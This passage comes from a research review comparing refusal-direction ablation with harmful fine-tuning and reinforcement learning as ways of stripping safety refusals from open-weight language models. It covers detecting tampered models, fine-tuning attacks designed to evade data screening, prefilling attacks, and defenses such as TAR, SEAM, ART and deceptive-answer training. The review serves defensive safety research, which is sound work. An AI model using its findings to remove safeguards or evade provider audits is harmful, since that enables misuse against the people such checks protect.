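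The best result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. Allowing none reduced detection to 6.2%. Combining several audits may be more stable. When another agent reviewed ten audits that used only the training data and questions, detection with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Some false alarms were reasonable. For example, one harmless job, in the Kashmiri language, had made the model refuse harmful requests less reliably.

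These rates apply to attacks designed to get past data screening. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning should be much easier for a provider to catch, because the provider can see the openly harmful requests and answers before training begins. Egler and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. A provider that offers it would see the harmful requests and the scoring rules, but the customer's data would contain no harmful answers.

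A provider could also examine activations and weights, which Egler and colleagues did not give their agent. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested a related method, an add-on that trains a model to report what it has learned. The researchers attached it to nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code. Only 7% to 28% of the models' answers revealed the training, but a program that summarized many answers correctly identified it in seven of the models. All nine had been attacked, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

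### Which attack is easier to detect

Standard single-direction ablation should be the easiest attack for a hosting site to detect if the site has a trusted copy of the original model. The site can calculate the refusal direction from that copy and knows exactly what form the edit takes in activations and weights. This reasoning is weaker for newer versions, such as the direction-free edits in Young's tests, which need not change each matrix by rank one.

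No study has compared how easily ablation and compliance training can be detected under the same conditions. Hurtado's altered models may include uncensored fine-tunes as well as ablated models, and Hurtado doesn't report separate detection rates for the two. In six Qwen models that Hurtado fully fine-tuned, E₁ stayed high even as the models stopped refusing, so the audit may also catch some compliance training. It would then show that someone had changed the model, but not which attack they had used.

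Without the original model for comparison, harmful fine-tuning may instead be easier to detect than ablation. Careless harmful fine-tuning can leave a model visibly worse at ordinary tasks, while an ablated model may seem normal until someone sends it a harmful request.

Fine-tuning providers face only compliance training, and they have the best chance of catching harmful fine-tuning if the harmful examples are not disguised. Harmful reinforcement learning on downloaded weights is probably the hardest attack to detect from the finished model, because it changes activations and general ability so little. That expectation is based mainly on Kabir and Tiganj's copies of two models. The closest test is Zhong and Raghunathan's study, which included five models that had learned backdoors through reinforcement learning on corrupted data. The monitor flagged more than 99% of these models' replies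 to requests containing the trigger. But a trigger gives the monitor an unusual signal to detect, and none of these detection studies reports results for a model trained through reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests without a trigger.

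## Which defences stop one attack but not the other

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop people from altering them, but can try to train the model so that alterations fail or gain the attacker little. Tests of these defenses also help show whether ablation and compliance training exploit the same weakness, because if they did, a defense that stopped one should usually stop the other.

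If a defence stops ablation but not fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that the two attacks differ in more than strength, because fine-tuning may simply be the stronger attack. The evidence is better when another model shows the opposite pattern, because a difference in strength can't explain both results.

### Refusals that explain themselves

Ordinary refusals are short and open with similar words regardless of the request. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this similarity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction, where ablation can delete it. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each contained a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They fine-tuned three small chat models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711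 ordinary requests and answers, and then ablated the models.

After ablation, the original models refused 14% to 21% of harmful requests, while the retrained ones refused 91% to 97%. The team argues that a longer refusal spreads the signal over many tokens and directions, so deleting one direction removes less of it. Consistent with this, ablation shrank the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by 26% to 38% in the original models, but by only 10% to 18% in the retrained ones. Ablation also damaged two of the retrained models more than their originals. The retrained Llama-2 7B lost 4.6 points on a test of academic knowledge, compared with 0.7 points for the original, and 11% of its replies became incoherent.

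Other explanations are possible. The retrained models write an overview before they refuse, and the attack measures the refusal direction just before the reply begins, when the models may be preparing to explain a topic. The judge also sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a reply that gave the harmless overview and never refused could count as a refusal. And the attack deleted only one direction at a time. If the signal is spread out, the obvious next test is to use methods that delete several directions. The experiments did not include fine-tuning, so they don't show whether this defense stops one attack but not the other.

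Other defences try to mislead the attacker about where the refusal signal is. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes one that adds a decoy signal to the activations on harmful requests, so that ablation deletes the decoy and leaves refusal intact. An attack adapted to the decoy succeeded 65% of the time.

### Training against probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the clearest pair of opposite results. A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for some property, here harmful content. The researchers started with an ablated copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model wrote answers, the probe scored the activations behind them, and training pushed those scores toward the harmless side while limiting changes to ordinary answers. With a fixed probe, the model could easily get harmless scores by shifting its activations without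 writing safer answers, so the researchers kept updating the probe during training.

After this training, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' replies to harmful requests, although the first section described the training as restoring refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were broken text.

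The table gives average StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests, where a higher score means a more harmful response. The second model was trained against a set of 16 probes. The starting scores are ranges because the team scored the models separately for each experiment.

| Model | Before attack | After ablation | After harmless fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on 20% to 100% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
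| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09–0.11 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Ablated Llama, trained against probes | 0.09–0.13 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.66–0.76 |

Of ablation and harmless fine-tuning, the ordinary model resisted only the fine-tuning, while the probe-trained model resisted only ablation, so neither attack is always stronger. Fine-tuning on harmful data worked against both models, although the probe-trained model stayed slightly less harmful.

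The probe-trained models' resistance to ablation may show only that ablation has no effect on safety that doesn't depend on refusing. The ablation program tried many edits and kept the one that left the fewest refusals, but these models hardly refused to begin with, so the search had little to guide it. An attack designed for such a model might do better. The resistance also depended on how the team updated the probes. When they trained a new probe from scratch after each step, ablation raised the score by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of four models.

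The weakness to harmless fine-tuning may also be specific to this setup, because the new safety training was only a small update to an ablated model. Applying the same training to a model that still had its original refusals would test this.

### Defenses built against fine-tuning

Two well-known defences, TAR and SEAM, aim to protect refusals from harmful fine-tuning. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates such an attack during training, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy still tends to refuse. SEAM tries to make harmful training ruin the model.

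SEAM works through gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights a small distance against it. Let g be the gradient for harmful answers and u the gradient for ordinary ones. A step of size η against g changes the loss on ordinary answers by about

−η (g·u)

SEAM trains the model until the gradients g and u point in roughly opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, so a step of harmful training raises the ordinary loss and makes ordinary answers worse. If g is (3, 4) and u is (−4, −3), the dot product is −24, and a step of size 0.01 raises the ordinary loss by 0.24. Ablation doesn't follow either gradient, so there is no reason to expect it to cause this damage.

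Kuo and colleagues tested both defenses against ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply before and after ablation, on three sets of requests.

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

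SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. The team also tried prefilling, which starts the model's reply with a few compliant words. This raised the rate by at most 9 percentage points in these models, but from 1% to 34% in a small Qwen model protected by SEAM.

The ablation figures are for a persistent attacker, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful reply. The rates for SEAM were 58%, 84% and 8% with a single version chosen in advance, but went back up to 70%, 96% and 93% with ten versions.

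TAR's apparent resistance is harder to judge. The paper reports a rate of 33% on HarmBench in its main results but 77% in another table for the same full search. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of academic knowledge from 68.0% to 47.4%, and a less capable model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it is worse at answering in general. Hossain and colleagues found a similar drop in a TAR model published by TAR's developers. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model, and only 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

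Kuo and colleagues then built a defence against ablation called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It simulates ablation during training and makes harmful answers less likely in the ablated copy. They ablated and fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B with each defence, using fine-tuning data that was 10% harmful.

| Defense | Harmful replies after fine-tuning | Harmful replies after ablation |
|---|---|---|
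| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART reduced the success of ablation by 34 points but had no effect on fine-tuning. TAR helped against both attacks, though more against fine-tuning. Against each attack, the two together did about as well as the better one alone, or slightly better, as one would expect if they protect against largely separate weaknesses. ART also made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

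Hossain and colleagues found the same gap in ReFAT, another defense that simulates ablation during training. Fine-tuning still made the ReFAT model highly harmful. They tested seven defenses on three models each, and none withstood all of their attacks, even though those attacks did not include ablation. With four of the defenses, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut Llama's MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT.

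Some defenses work against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to a short training run on data that was 2% harmful, then tuned a defense called Booster against that attack. The StrongREJECT score of the attacked Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, the model still scored at least 0.82 with every version of the defenses they tuned this way. A defense may therefore help a company that sells fine-tuning and screens the data, but do little to protect weights that anyone can download.

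### Safety introduced during pretraining

The defenses so far change a finished model, but a developer can also change the text that the model learns from. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining differed only in its safety measures. Some versions learned only from text that a classifier had rated safe. Others also learned from unsafe passages rewritten to be educational or cautionary, from labels that marked text as harmful, or from conversations containing refusals. The last version combined all of these.

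The team ablated each version and tested it on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Before ablation, the version with filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful requests than any other, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding labels or refusals made the model more resistant to ablation, and the full combination lost the least. The paper concludes that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, but none of the six versions was trained on refusals without also having filtered and rewritten text.

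The attack was probably weak, too. It had no effect on a Qwen3 model, although Halloran removed most of another Qwen3 model's refusals by ablation. The attack may have been weak because, according to the paper's description, the researchers subtracted each group's own average from its activations before looking for a direction. This removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which is what standard ablation deletes. The ranking of the six versions is still informative, but a stronger attack might remove many of the remaining refusals. The study did not test fine-tuning.

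### Removing the knowledge

Both attacks are dangerous mainly because the model already knows how to help. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology by removing text about it before pretraining. A search for suspicious terms flagged 8% to 10% of documents. One version of the filter removed all of them, and another used a classifier to restore harmless ones for the later stage of training. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

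The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. They still did poorly after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the comparison defenses could withstand.

These models had no refusal training, so ablation had no refusals to remove. The same filtering should still limit what ablation can achieve in a chat model, because ablation adds no knowledge. A small amount of harmful fine-tuning has the same limitation, since it can teach a model to comply without teaching it the necessary knowledge. But an attacker with enough suitable text can restore that knowledge by training the model on the missing subject. The experiments show only that this takes much more data than restoring compliance does.

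An attacker can also supply the knowledge without any training. The filtered models could use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Adding another defence helped against this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and retrieved documents together. Filtering also offers little protection against requests that need no specialist knowledge, such as writing a defamatory article.

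### Wrong answers after an attack

*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusals, and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. Russinovich simulated ablation during training and taught the model to respond under it with plausible answers that contain a critical error. The unablated model still learned to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones normally.

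A simpler experiment shows that a model can learn one behavior for its ordinary state and another that appears only after ablation. Russinovich trained copies of Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When trained under simulated ablation, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of replies normally and 99.98% after a real ablation. When trained without simulated ablation, it wrote the phrase in 78.31% of replies normally and 0.14% after a real ablation.

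The defense met its targets in seven of eight models. After ablation, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to new hazardous requests, depending on the model, contained an error that a judge model classified as fatal, meaning the procedure would fail as written. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than in ablated models without the defense. In the eighth model, only 20% of answers contained a fatal error.

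Harmful reinforcement learning did not remove the errors. After this attack, 53% to 63% of the defended Qwen3-14B's answers to new requests were fatally flawed, compared with 7% to 8% of those from undefended copies. This fits the earlier point that a judge may reward a confident wrong answer as much as a correct one.

Training a model to imitate answers can give it new information, so the effect depends on the training data. The table shows Russinovich's results from fine-tuning the ablated Qwen3-14B. The last column is the share of critical details, such as quantities, that an answer got right.

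| Ablated Qwen3-14B | Fatally flawed answers | Correct critical details |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defense | 20% | about 52% |
| With the defense | 83% | 16% |
| With the defense, then harmless fine-tuning | 42% | 16% |
| With the defense, then another model's harmful answers | 30% | 38% |
| With the defense, then deliberately false harmful answers | 87% | 15% |

Harmless fine-tuning made the answers vaguer, so fewer contained a fatal error, but it did not make them more accurate. Only training on another model's harmful answers restored much correct content. An undefended copy given the same training also got 38% of the details right, so the content probably came from the new data. This supports the earlier point that imitation, unlike reward training, can teach a model new content.

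The defense has serious limits. Someone who combined 64 answers to the same request could reconstruct a usable procedure for 8% of the tested requests with Qwen3-14B and 63% with Qwen3.5-27B. A jailbreak prompt that works on the unablated model doesn't trigger the errors. Wrong answers may also be dangerous. An audit found a possible increase in danger in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who innocently use an altered copy could also receive confident falsehoods.

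### Comparing the defenses

In the table below, "untested" means that the studies discussed above report no result.

| Defense | Ablation | Harmful fine-tuning | Harmful reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Refusals that explain themselves | Mostly holds against deleting one direction | Untested | Untested |
| Training against probes | Mostly holds | Fails, as it does with harmless data | Untested |
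| ART | Partly holds | No effect | Untested |
| TAR | Partly holds, but results conflict | Partly holds against mild attacks | Untested |
| SEAM | Fails | Little effect | Untested |
| Combined safety measures in pretraining | Mostly holds against a weak version | Untested | Untested |
| Dangerous knowledge removed from pretraining data | Untested, but little to release | Resists relearning up to the tested limit | Untested |
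| Deceptive answers | Refusals go, but most answers are flawed | Depends on the accuracy of the training answers | Most answers remain flawed |

ART and training against probes can block much of ablation's effect without stopping harmful fine-tuning, but no defense in the table clearly does the opposite. TAR comes closest, but it also made ablation less effective. The best example of a model that keeps its refusals after training but loses them after ablation is ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, and that training was harmless.

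The nearly empty last column is also a problem, because results for fine-tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning. SEAM, for example, relies on the gradient for a fixed set of harmful answers, but reinforcement learning trains on answers the model writes itself.

### Refusals that return after ablation

Ablation isn't always permanent. Halloran fine-tuned his ablated models on a large, general set of instructions and answers, and all six began to refuse more harmful requests. He reports a recovery of between 40.5% and 69.8% in the three chat models. One reasoning model then refused more often than it had before ablation. The models also became worse at writing jailbreak prompts. Their success fell by an average of 45.3% according to the results section, though the introduction gives 37.5%. Their ability to help with cyberattacks fell in three models and rose in the other three.

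This can repair an altered model but doesn't protect one from attack, since an attacker has no reason to do it. Halloran doesn't explain why it works. Later training may change the edited weights enough to undo part of the deletion. If the model can still recognize harm, ordinary training might reconnect that recognition to refusal. The training data may also have included some refusals.

Other experiments suggest the choice of fine-tuning data matters. Russinovich's ablated Qwen3-14B still refused nothing after fine-tuning on harmless laboratory protocols, and the ablated Llama trained against probes became much more harmful after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. Halloran did not give his jailbreak-tuned models the same extra training, so we can't tell from his results whether refusals return more easily after ablation than after compliance training. Kabir and Tiganj's repair test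 suggests they might, since restoring the refusal direction worked far better on ablated copies than on fine-tuned ones.

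## What the difference shows about how safety training works

Ablation can remove most refusals by deleting one direction, while harmful fine-tuning often makes changes throughout the model. Researchers have used results like these to support three accounts of safety training. In the gate account, safety training adds a thin barrier in front of knowledge that stays intact. In the parts account, it builds or strengthens separate abilities to recognize harm, decide to refuse and word the refusal. In the bottleneck account, refusal involves much of the model, but most of it passes through one narrow point, which ablation breaks. More than one account can be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about what survives an attack and whether a simple repair should work.

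### A gate at the start of the reply

The best-known case for a thin gate comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up to the 2023 fine-tuning experiments described earlier. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability that a model writes a complete harmful answer is a product:

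P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening)

Suppose a model writes the opening of a harmful answer with a probability of 0.5 and, given that opening, writes the rest with a probability of 0.9. The full answer then has a probability of 0.45. Safety training could cut that to 0.0009 by lowering the first probability to 0.001 and leaving the second unchanged. The model would then look safe, but anyone who supplied the opening would still get the rest with a probability of 0.9.

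Llama-2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing base models to start their replies with similar phrases reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in the Llama-2 base model, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in a Gemma base model. Safety training therefore only had to make the models begin with a refusal, because the base models could already continue one.

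Llama-2 Chat gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. The chat model's predictions on harmful answers differed from the base model's mostly over the first few tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. A base model tends to continue a text the way it began, so after "I cannot" it is already likely to produce the rest of a refusal, leaving little for training to change there. The paper proves that, under such conditions, both imitation training and a common form of preference training mainly change the early tokens.

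This could explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, six training steps raised Llama-2 Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first tokens changed most. Because this is only a correlation, the team also penalized changes to the first five tokens during the attack. With the penalty, the rate after training was 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and in Gemma it was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. The models still learned ordinary tasks almost as well, so the penalty had not simply blocked learning. The change at the start of the reply therefore seems to have been necessary for this attack to work.

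A second experiment is less favorable to the theory. The team trained Llama-2 Chat on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Afterwards, attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful reply succeeded less than 5% of the time. The model was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, though less so in several cases. If shallow training were the main reason such fine-tuning works, the deeper training should have blocked it. The extra training was small, so a more thorough version might protect the model better.

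Later studies suggest that how far into a reply safety training has an effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged method with standard training on preferred and rejected replies, and measured how much each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. Since even the standard method had some effect in that range, "a few tokens deep" describes where most of the change is, not a sharp boundary.

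*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment and commit to a decision before replying. After training, the model's difference from the untrained model was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. Control over whether the model complies seems to have moved from the opening words to the decision, although *ShallowDefend* also found that the training made the reply itself harder to corrupt.

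### A small change in the weights

A gate could also be thin in the sense that it is a small change to the weights that matters only for harmful requests. This is a separate claim from the one about opening words, because such a change could affect every token of a reply.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied safety training mainly in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with something to apply it to, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe. In English terms, "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe, but "design a bomb" is not. Safety training taught the models to respond to unsafe inputs with one fixed token.

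If W is a weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change, the matrix's output for an activation a becomes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

The added term, ΔWa, was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that W could barely produce, which moved the unsafe inputs into a separate cluster. Successful jailbreaks produced activations like those of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect on them.

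The team then scaled the change ΔW by a factor α, giving W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 steadily moved the two clusters apart. Raising it above 1 made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This is better evidence than the clusters alone because it shows that the change controls the behavior.

The toy models also developed something like a refusal direction. After safety training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. But every unsafe input had the same one-token answer, which may be why one direction accounted for so much. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama models by comparing base models with chat models, but those differ in everything the chat models learned in becoming assistants, not just in safety training.

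Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety component in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. They took the main directions of the weight change that turned each base model into a chat model, and of a change produced by training on safe answers. Harmful fine-tuning did not use these directions more than training on mathematics did, as it should have if they were specific to safety. Restricting an update to these directions, instead of random ones, made the models better at mathematics after mathematical training and more harmful after harmful training.

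They also tried removing the same directions from an update that combined mathematics with harmful examples. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability, but removing random directions reduced harmfulness by a similar amount with less loss of ability. The weight changes from safety training and harmful training were never the most similar pair in their comparisons, and were sometimes the least similar. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning does not simply reverse safety training.

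The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jain and colleagues asked which inputs a weight change affects, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether its directions are useful for anything else. A change could act mainly on harmful requests and still use directions that matter for other learning. Even the training on safe answers must have taught the base models a good deal about answering questions, so it taught more than safety. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a developer could simply find the safety component in a chat model's weights and protect it.

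The claim that knowledge stays intact has firmer support. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, copied activations between true and false statements to find where Llama-3.1-8B stores simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The resulting maps for the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Activations copied from the base model usually worked in the chat model, but those copied from the chat model often failed in the base model, so chat training had added new representations without displacing the old ones. The facts tested were harmless, but there is no obvious reason a model would store dangerous ones differently.

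### Separate parts for recognizing, deciding and wording

The attacks leave models with different abilities. If safety training only added a gate, the models should be much the same whichever attack removed it. The table collects the results from earlier sections.

| Part | Ablation | Harmful fine-tuning | Harmful reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing harm | Mostly survives in Llama, weaker in Qwen | Often damaged, depending on the training data | Mostly survives |
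| Deciding to refuse | Fails for most harmful requests | Fails | Signal partly survives but rarely leads to refusal |
| Wording a refusal | Probably survives | Weakened, even when the reply starts with a refusal | Probably survives |

The last row is the least certain. Ablated copies refuse again when a repair restores the refusal direction, so they must still be able to write a refusal. The entry for reinforcement learning is inferred only from how strongly the copies trained that way responded to reflection.

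The parts account fits most of the repair and reflection results. Restoring the refusal direction should help when an attack has damaged the decision to refuse and little else, and it worked well after ablation but poorly after fine-tuning. Reflection should help when a model can still recognize harm, and it did help the copies trained by reinforcement learning. The main exception is that reflection also helped the fine-tuned Llama in the revised version of Kabir and Tiganj's paper.

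Evidence that harm and refusal have separate signals in unattacked models is important because general damage from fine-tuning can't explain it. Such damage could explain why the repair fails, even if the gate account is right and refusal has only one part. Fine-tuning may have removed the gate and also damaged the rest of the model.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds to that evidence. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies and read the model's activations there. These activations distinguished harmful from harmless replies more clearly the further the reply had gone, while activations at the reply's own tokens distinguished them much less clearly. A model's activations may therefore still indicate harm while it continues a harmful answer. If so, safety training's control over the reply is shallow, but the model's internal detection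 of harm is not. Kuo and colleagues measured activations without inserting such tokens, which might help explain why they saw activations on harmful requests become more like those on harmless requests during a reply.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) builds a defense on this distinction. The defense reinforces refusals while a model trains on harmful data, on the view that a model can behave unsafely and still retain its information about harm.

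Models may also have a part that produces harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one set of weights supports harmful answers of many kinds. After the researchers pruned these weights, fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples only partly restored the models' ability to give such answers. The researchers read the replies by hand and found that some had the form of a harmful answer but no usable content, and that StrongREJECT could score these too high. On the simplest gate account, a model can use its knowledge to answer a harmful request once the gate is removed. The pruning result suggests that the model also needs a way to turn that knowledge into a harmful answer. Compliance training can rebuild this ability, but it is not obvious how ablation could.

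### A bottleneck in a wider system

Some refusals survive ablation, so the deleted direction is probably not the whole mechanism. Llama-2's default system prompt restored most of the ablated model's refusals, and reflection made other ablated models less harmful. Both results make sense if refusal normally depends on one direction but can occur without it when the prompt strongly encourages refusal.

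The different directions that Joad and colleagues found for different kinds of refusal also fit this account. They conclude that pushing activations along a single line hides the many features behind a refusal. Such an experiment can show that a direction controls refusal, but not how many mechanisms contribute to it.

Models also differ in how much their refusals depend on a single direction. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in a chat model that other developers had trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base model by imitation alone. Deleting the direction from that model reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 99% to 79%. Deleting the same direction from Meta's own chat model, which has the same base, reduced refusals from 98% to 36%. So how well an edit works depends on how the model uses the direction, as well as on the direction itself.

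Refusal may depend on a single direction because the refusals in the training data are repetitive, as Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected. Jain and colleagues' toy models, which used a single fixed response, fit this idea. Neither study varied the uniformity of the refusals while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation is still a guess. If it is right, the single direction reflects how developers usually write refusals more than how models represent harm.

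### How much was there before safety training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models, and both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The base models' rates are rough, because small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how they reply.

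Adding the refusal direction to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, whether researchers computed the direction from the base model or the chat model. Deleting it removed nearly all their refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism these models already had. Arditi and colleagues also found the direction in base models and suggest that safety training repurposes it.

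But these base models may have learned to refuse from chatbots' output. Both came out after ChatGPT, and the web text they were trained on could have included ChatGPT's refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen's developers have used their own models to write training text. The researchers therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT.

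LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version were long and moralizing. Adding the base model's own refusal direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model said that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Deleting that direction did not stop either model from refusing, although deleting the chat version's own direction did stop the chat version from refusing. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than the others, so the difference may not come from its data.

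In a reply to a reader, the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, trained on a known public text dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Some tendency to refuse therefore comes from ordinary text, perhaps because people in it often turn down harmful requests. Modern chat models probably need examples to produce their polished refusals, either in the pretraining data or in later training.

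Du and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the results for Qwen and Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's refusal direction barely resembled the chat model's, and deleting it from the chat model reduced refusals only from 98% to 95%. Adding it made the chat model refuse just 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when they added the chat model's own direction. They concluded that safety training changes the refusal direction, both in Llama and in the small Qwen and Gemma models they tested.

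The two studies mostly transferred the direction opposite ways between models, however. Kissane and colleagues showed that a direction taken from a chat model can control refusal in a base model. Du and colleagues took the direction from a base model and found that it usually couldn't control refusal in a chat model. Both findings can be true if the base model already responds to the direction but uses it too weakly for it to show up when its average activations on harmful and harmless requests are compared. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between those averages would mostly reflect other things, such as subject matter. The results from LLaMA 1 still suggest that safety training sometimes builds a new mechanism instead of strengthening an old one.

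### What an attack cannot show about training

Even if deleting one direction stops refusal, it doesn't follow that safety training consists of adding that direction. Many claims about safety training rely on this kind of inference from attacks. Suppose that refusing takes three steps, each with its own probability of success, and that the model refuses only if all three succeed. Blocking any one step would then stop refusal, even if safety training had strengthened all three.

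| Step | Success before safety training | Success after | Refusal rate if deleted | Refusal rate if reset to its earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing harm | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% | 77% |
| Deciding to refuse | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0% | 18% |
| Wording the refusal | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0% | 43% |

Safety training raises the refusal rate from 9% (0.90 × 0.20 × 0.50) to 81%. Deleting any step, even the recognition step that training barely changed, brings the rate to zero. Deletion therefore shows that the model needs a step to refuse, but not whether safety training created that step. Resetting a step to its value before safety training is more informative because the drop in refusals reflects how much training changed that step.

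An experiment by Lee and colleagues, which both Arditi and colleagues and Du and colleagues describe, shows the same problem in a real model. Training had made the model less toxic by teaching it many small offsets, spread throughout the model, that avoided the vectors promoting toxic text. The vectors themselves remained, and rescaling a small number of weights undid the training. Someone who saw only that rescaling might have concluded that the training had made an equally small change.

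Harmful fine-tuning often changes activations widely, but this doesn't mean that refusals were stored widely or that removing them required so much change. The copies that Kabir and Tiganj trained by reinforcement learning complied just as fully with much less change.

The small drift from reinforcement learning doesn't show that safety training made only a small change, because an attack can leave the refusal mechanism in place and add something that overrides it. Even an exact record of what such an attack changed would reveal little about what safety training had built.

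### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better test would start with a base model whose pretraining text is public, so that researchers could check the text for refusals copied from other chatbots. They would train two chat models from this base model in the same way, except that one would get safety examples and the other would get the same number of harmless examples. Differences between the two chat models would mostly reflect safety training, unlike differences between a base model and a chat model.

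Next, for each request, the researchers would replace the safety-trained twin's activation along one direction, or in one group of attention heads, with the value from the twin without safety training. They would also copy only the safety-trained twin's value along the refusal direction into the other twin. Both tests should include harmless requests, to check that the model isn't just refusing everything.

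The second transfer would help distinguish the gate account from the bottleneck account. If the gate account is right and the direction is nearly all that safety training added, the untrained twin should refuse harmful requests as reliably as the trained one, including when someone rewords them or supplies the start of an answer. If the direction is only a bottleneck, deleting it would still stop most refusals in the trained twin, but transferring it to the untrained twin would only partly reproduce them. If the parts account is right, resetting the recognition signal should change the model's judgments of harm, while resetting the decision should change its refusals but not those judgments.

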